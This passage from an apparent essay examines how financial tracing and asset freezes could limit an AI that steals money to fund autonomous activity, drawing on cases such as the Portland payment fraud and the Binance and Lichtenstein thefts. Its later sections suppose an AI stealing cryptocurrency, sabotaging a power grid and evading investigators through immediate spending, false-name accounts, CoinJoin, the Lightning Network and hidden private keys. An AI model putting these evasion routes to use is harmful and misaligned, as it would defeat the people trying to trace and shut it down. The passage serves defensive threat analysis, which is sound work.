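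The FBI already knew the account because it had asked for a freeze on it after the theft from the Missouri home buyer. The FBI says that freeze led the receiving bank to ask the city's bank whether Portland's payment was genuine. The query came on 25 March, the day the payment was due to settle. At 2:03 that afternoon, Portland's treasurer wrote to colleagues that they had little time to cancel the payment, and at 3:22 the deputy controller asked for a block on it.

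Published reports differ on what raised the alarm. ENR attributes it to the impostor's attempt on 24 March to redirect the payment to yet another account. But the city's lawyer believed the impostor tried this because he had learned that the first account was under investigation. The Missouri freeze may therefore have led to the alarm in either case, by making the bank suspicious or by making the impostor careless.

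The accounts also differ on the dates and how the money came back. The FBI places the Portland case in April, which is probably when its local office told the Recovery Asset Team. It also describes a recall of the payment, but according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025), the money was still in the Chase account on 16 April, when agents seized it under a warrant. The city got it back in late August. The impostor had meanwhile called the city ten times to ask about the payment.

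The FBI freeze came too late to prevent the Missouri theft, but it helped a bank question the next payment within four days. If the home buyer had noticed the theft two months later, Portland's money might have arrived in an account that nobody was watching. A warning about an account is useful only while someone might use the account again.

Warnings about cryptocurrency addresses can go out of date much sooner. After the Binance theft, American agencies published an alert urging companies to block transactions involving the hackers' addresses. Within a week the hackers had used more than 20,000 wallets and made at least 65,000 transactions, or about one every nine seconds on average. A fixed list could not keep up, although software that follows the coins from a listed address might.

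A description of the method stays useful longer than a wallet address, since inventing a new kind of fraud takes more work than creating a wallet. The Binance hackers first deceived an engineer with a fake job interview. A warning about such interviews could protect another exchange a year later.

The FBI also contacts people who are still paying fraudsters. In 2025 its Operation Level Up warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them about $226 million, or $60,000 each, though the saving could be smaller because some victims might have stopped paying anyway. The information about their earlier payments came too late to recover much of that money, but early enough to warn them before they sold a house or emptied a pension to pay more.

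### A single act and a long campaign

All of these uses assume that the AI still depends on something people can seize or shut off, that enough records survive, and that somebody can still act on them. Two invented cases show how much these assumptions matter.

In the first, an AI steals $500,000 in cryptocurrency at 1 a.m. on a Sunday. By 2 a.m. it has bought stolen passwords to a power company's control system, and by 5 a.m. it has damaged equipment that will take a year to replace. A report would come too late to prevent the damage whether it arrived 58 days later or the next morning.

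Investigators might still find whoever sold the passwords, and that person may be selling others. They might also learn which model carried out the attack and ask its developer to withdraw it. Both steps help if the AI or another like it would attack again, but achieve very little if the AI already has everything it wanted. If the damage were so widespread that banks, courts and police could no longer function, nobody could use the trace. Better security at the power company would do far more good in this case than faster financial reporting.

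In the second case, an AI steals $600,000 and spends $2,000 a day on servers and hired workers, so the money lasts 300 days. The table assumes that the authorities then freeze whatever remains and that the AI has no other income.

| Authorities act after | Money left to freeze | Days of activity prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $598,000 | 299 |
| 58 days | $484,000 | 242 |
| 180 days | $240,000 | 120 |
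| 328 days | Nothing | None |

The 58 days are how long the student's bank took to file, and the last row adds nine months of analysis. Here a slow response prevents about four-fifths of the campaign if it comes at the filing deadline, but none of it if an FIU then takes nine months. Each day of delay lets the same amount of the campaign go ahead, so acting sooner helps at any point until the money runs out.

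This account of the second case is optimistic. The AI might do most of its harm in the first month, or earn enough to replace the frozen money. It might also have a copy running on a server that investigators missed. But even an incomplete trace would force it to find new money and new suppliers.

### Whether later punishment deters

When the government seized the Colonial ransom, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said it wanted to make such attacks "more costly and less profitable". Slow tracing can help because a criminal who expects to be caught in five years may decide not to steal today. Lichtenstein received a five-year prison sentence, and his wife, who had helped him launder the coins, also pleaded guilty. Their case may have discouraged others, but the convictions can't show whether it did, because thefts that people decide not to attempt leave no record.

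Punishment has not stopped hackers who are beyond the reach of the courts. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft in February 2025 and for the Binance theft 20 months later. The Associated Press article *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that American officials have repeatedly accused the country of using such schemes to raise money for its government. North Korea denies responsibility for the thefts.

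An AI might care about losing its money or being shut down, since either would interfere with its goals, even though the threat of prison would mean nothing to it. If it expected investigators to find it within two months, it might give up on a plan that needed six. It might equally choose a plan that took one night, or try harder to hide. The prospect of being traced could therefore make an AI's behaviour safer or more dangerous, and there is no good evidence yet on which is more likely.

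Deterrence may work better on the people an AI needs. A student who has read about mules going to prison might refuse to lend out an account, and a hosting company that expects questions about its customers might check them more carefully. Either would make accounts or servers harder to get, before any theft took place. Deterrence works only on people who suspect they are doing something wrong. It could not have deterred the New York law firm, or a freelancer who believed the AI was an ordinary client.

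### If the AI spends at once or leaves a false trail

A capable AI could learn from these cases. Lichtenstein lost most of his bitcoin because he left it in a wallet for five years, so an AI might spend everything at once. According to Global Ledger, human thieves in about a fifth of the 2025 hacks had already sent all the money to exchanges or mixers before the public knew about the theft.

Slow tracing probably achieves little if the AI has already spent its money on information or a one-off service. It is more useful if the AI bought computing power. Even if the AI paid a hosting company for a year in advance, the company could still switch off the servers after two months. Spending early would protect the AI from a freeze on its wallet but make it more dependent on one supplier.

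An AI can also spend stolen money only as fast as it can find things to buy. It could spend $40,000 on servers in an afternoon, but it would struggle to spend the $6.3 billion taken from Binance, because purchases on that scale would attract attention or exceed what suppliers had to sell. Very large thefts are therefore likely to leave unspent money for investigators to find, even if the thief is in a hurry.

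The AI might instead use accounts that don't lead investigators to anyone. Portland's money went to such an account, and months later the police had arrested nobody. The city still recovered all of it, because a false name hides who controls an account but not how much money is in it. Such accounts are a much bigger problem when the money has moved on and investigators need to know who sent it.

Some trails do disappear. In August 2025, thieves took about $48 million from the exchange BtcTurk and sent some of the bitcoin through CoinJoin and the Lightning Network. CoinJoin combines several people's payments in one transaction, so an outsider can't easily tell which output belongs to whom. The Lightning Network lets users pay each other without recording each payment on the public ledger. If nobody kept a record of a payment, extra time won't help an investigator trace it.

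Investigators may be able to start from what the money bought. If a hosting company notices that one of its servers is attacking other computers, it can look up how the customer paid and trace the money backwards. The payment might lead to a wallet that is also used to rent servers elsewhere, even if the origin of the money remains unknown.

The AI would also have to keep its private keys somewhere it could use them. Lichtenstein stored his in an online account, where investigators found them. An AI might make its keys harder to seize by encrypting them or dividing them among several computers. But software that pays its own bills needs regular access to a key, so investigators who take control of the right server while it is running may find a usable one.
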